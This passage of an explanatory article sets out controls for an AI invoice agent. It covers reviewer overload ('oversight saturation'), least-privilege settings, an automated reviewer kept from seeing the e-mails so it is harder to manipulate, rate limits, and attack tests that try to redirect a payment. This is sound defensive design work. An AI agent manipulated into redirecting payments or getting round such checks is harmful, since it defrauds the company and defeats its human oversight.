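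The simulation is more useful for thinking about workload. If a clerk starts each day fresh with a capacity of 25, reliability is 90% at the 30th request but only 30% at the 60th. Two clerks with 30 requests each would do much better than one with 60. *Law at the Speed of AI* therefore proposes limiting the rate of requests. If too many arrive, the system would narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver.

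A company may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and warns that it can exist long before a specific failure gets through. A queue that clerks clear every day looks healthy even if they have stopped reading the requests. Planting bad requests in the queue would reveal the problem, but it would also add slightly to the reviewers' workload.

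### Configuring the invoice agent

When the accounts department applies all four principles together, its most important decision is to let the agent only draft changes to bank details. After the phone call to the supplier, the clerk approves the change, which is then entered through the clerk's own login. If the approval software fails, the agent still can't make the change because its own account lacks permission. However, the clerk's login becomes a more attractive target, and the supplier's payment has to wait for the call.

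The department uses the same arrangement for the other gated actions, and the agent still can't release any payment.

| Principle | Setting | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can read one mailbox, look up orders, correct addresses and prepare payments within the order's value | An unusual invoice waits until a person handles it |
| Least privilege | Only the administrator can change the agent's settings | A clerk who finds a faulty limit can't fix it immediately |
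| Human oversight | One clerk handles about 30 requests a day, and a second takes any beyond 40 | The company has to train a second clerk and keep some of their time free |
| Human oversight | The manager plants one bad request a week | Clerks spend time on fake work, and the company collects data about them |
| Monitoring | An automated reviewer checks the 400 daily calls that change something, without seeing the e-mails | It is harder to manipulate but can't tell who asked for a change |
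| Monitoring | A fifth proposed change of bank details in one day pauses the agent | Genuine invoices are late when several suppliers change banks at once |
| Monitoring | The log records changes in full, summarises lookups and encrypts account numbers | Investigators have less detail and need someone with the key |
| Attack testing | The full set of tests runs in an isolated copy before any change of model, tool or permission | Improvements and some security fixes arrive later |
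| Attack testing | A specialist spends several days a year trying to redirect a payment | Other risks get less of the testing budget |

The automated reviewer can block a call or refer it to a clerk, but it can't approve anything that requires a person. Its mistakes therefore can't remove the clerk's check. Ordinary code enforces the daily limit on bank changes and the cap on payments, so neither depends on the reviewer. The administrator should allow urgent security fixes to skip part of the test set, as long as the remaining tests run soon afterwards.

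These settings would take a little under two hours of staff time a day, not counting the weekly check of address changes. The 30 requests take an hour and a half, the day's phone call might take 15 minutes, and the reviewer's false alarms add about six minutes.

Microsoft sells an agent for similar work with a stricter limit. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* explains that the agent watches a chosen mailbox for invoices, matches them to suppliers and creates draft purchase documents for a person to review. Users need a specific right to configure it, according to Microsoft. The accounts department could start the same way, with a clerk checking the draft for every invoice. At one minute each, 300 drafts a day would take five hours. A reviewer like the one in Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, would fall to 20% reliability after little more than an hour.
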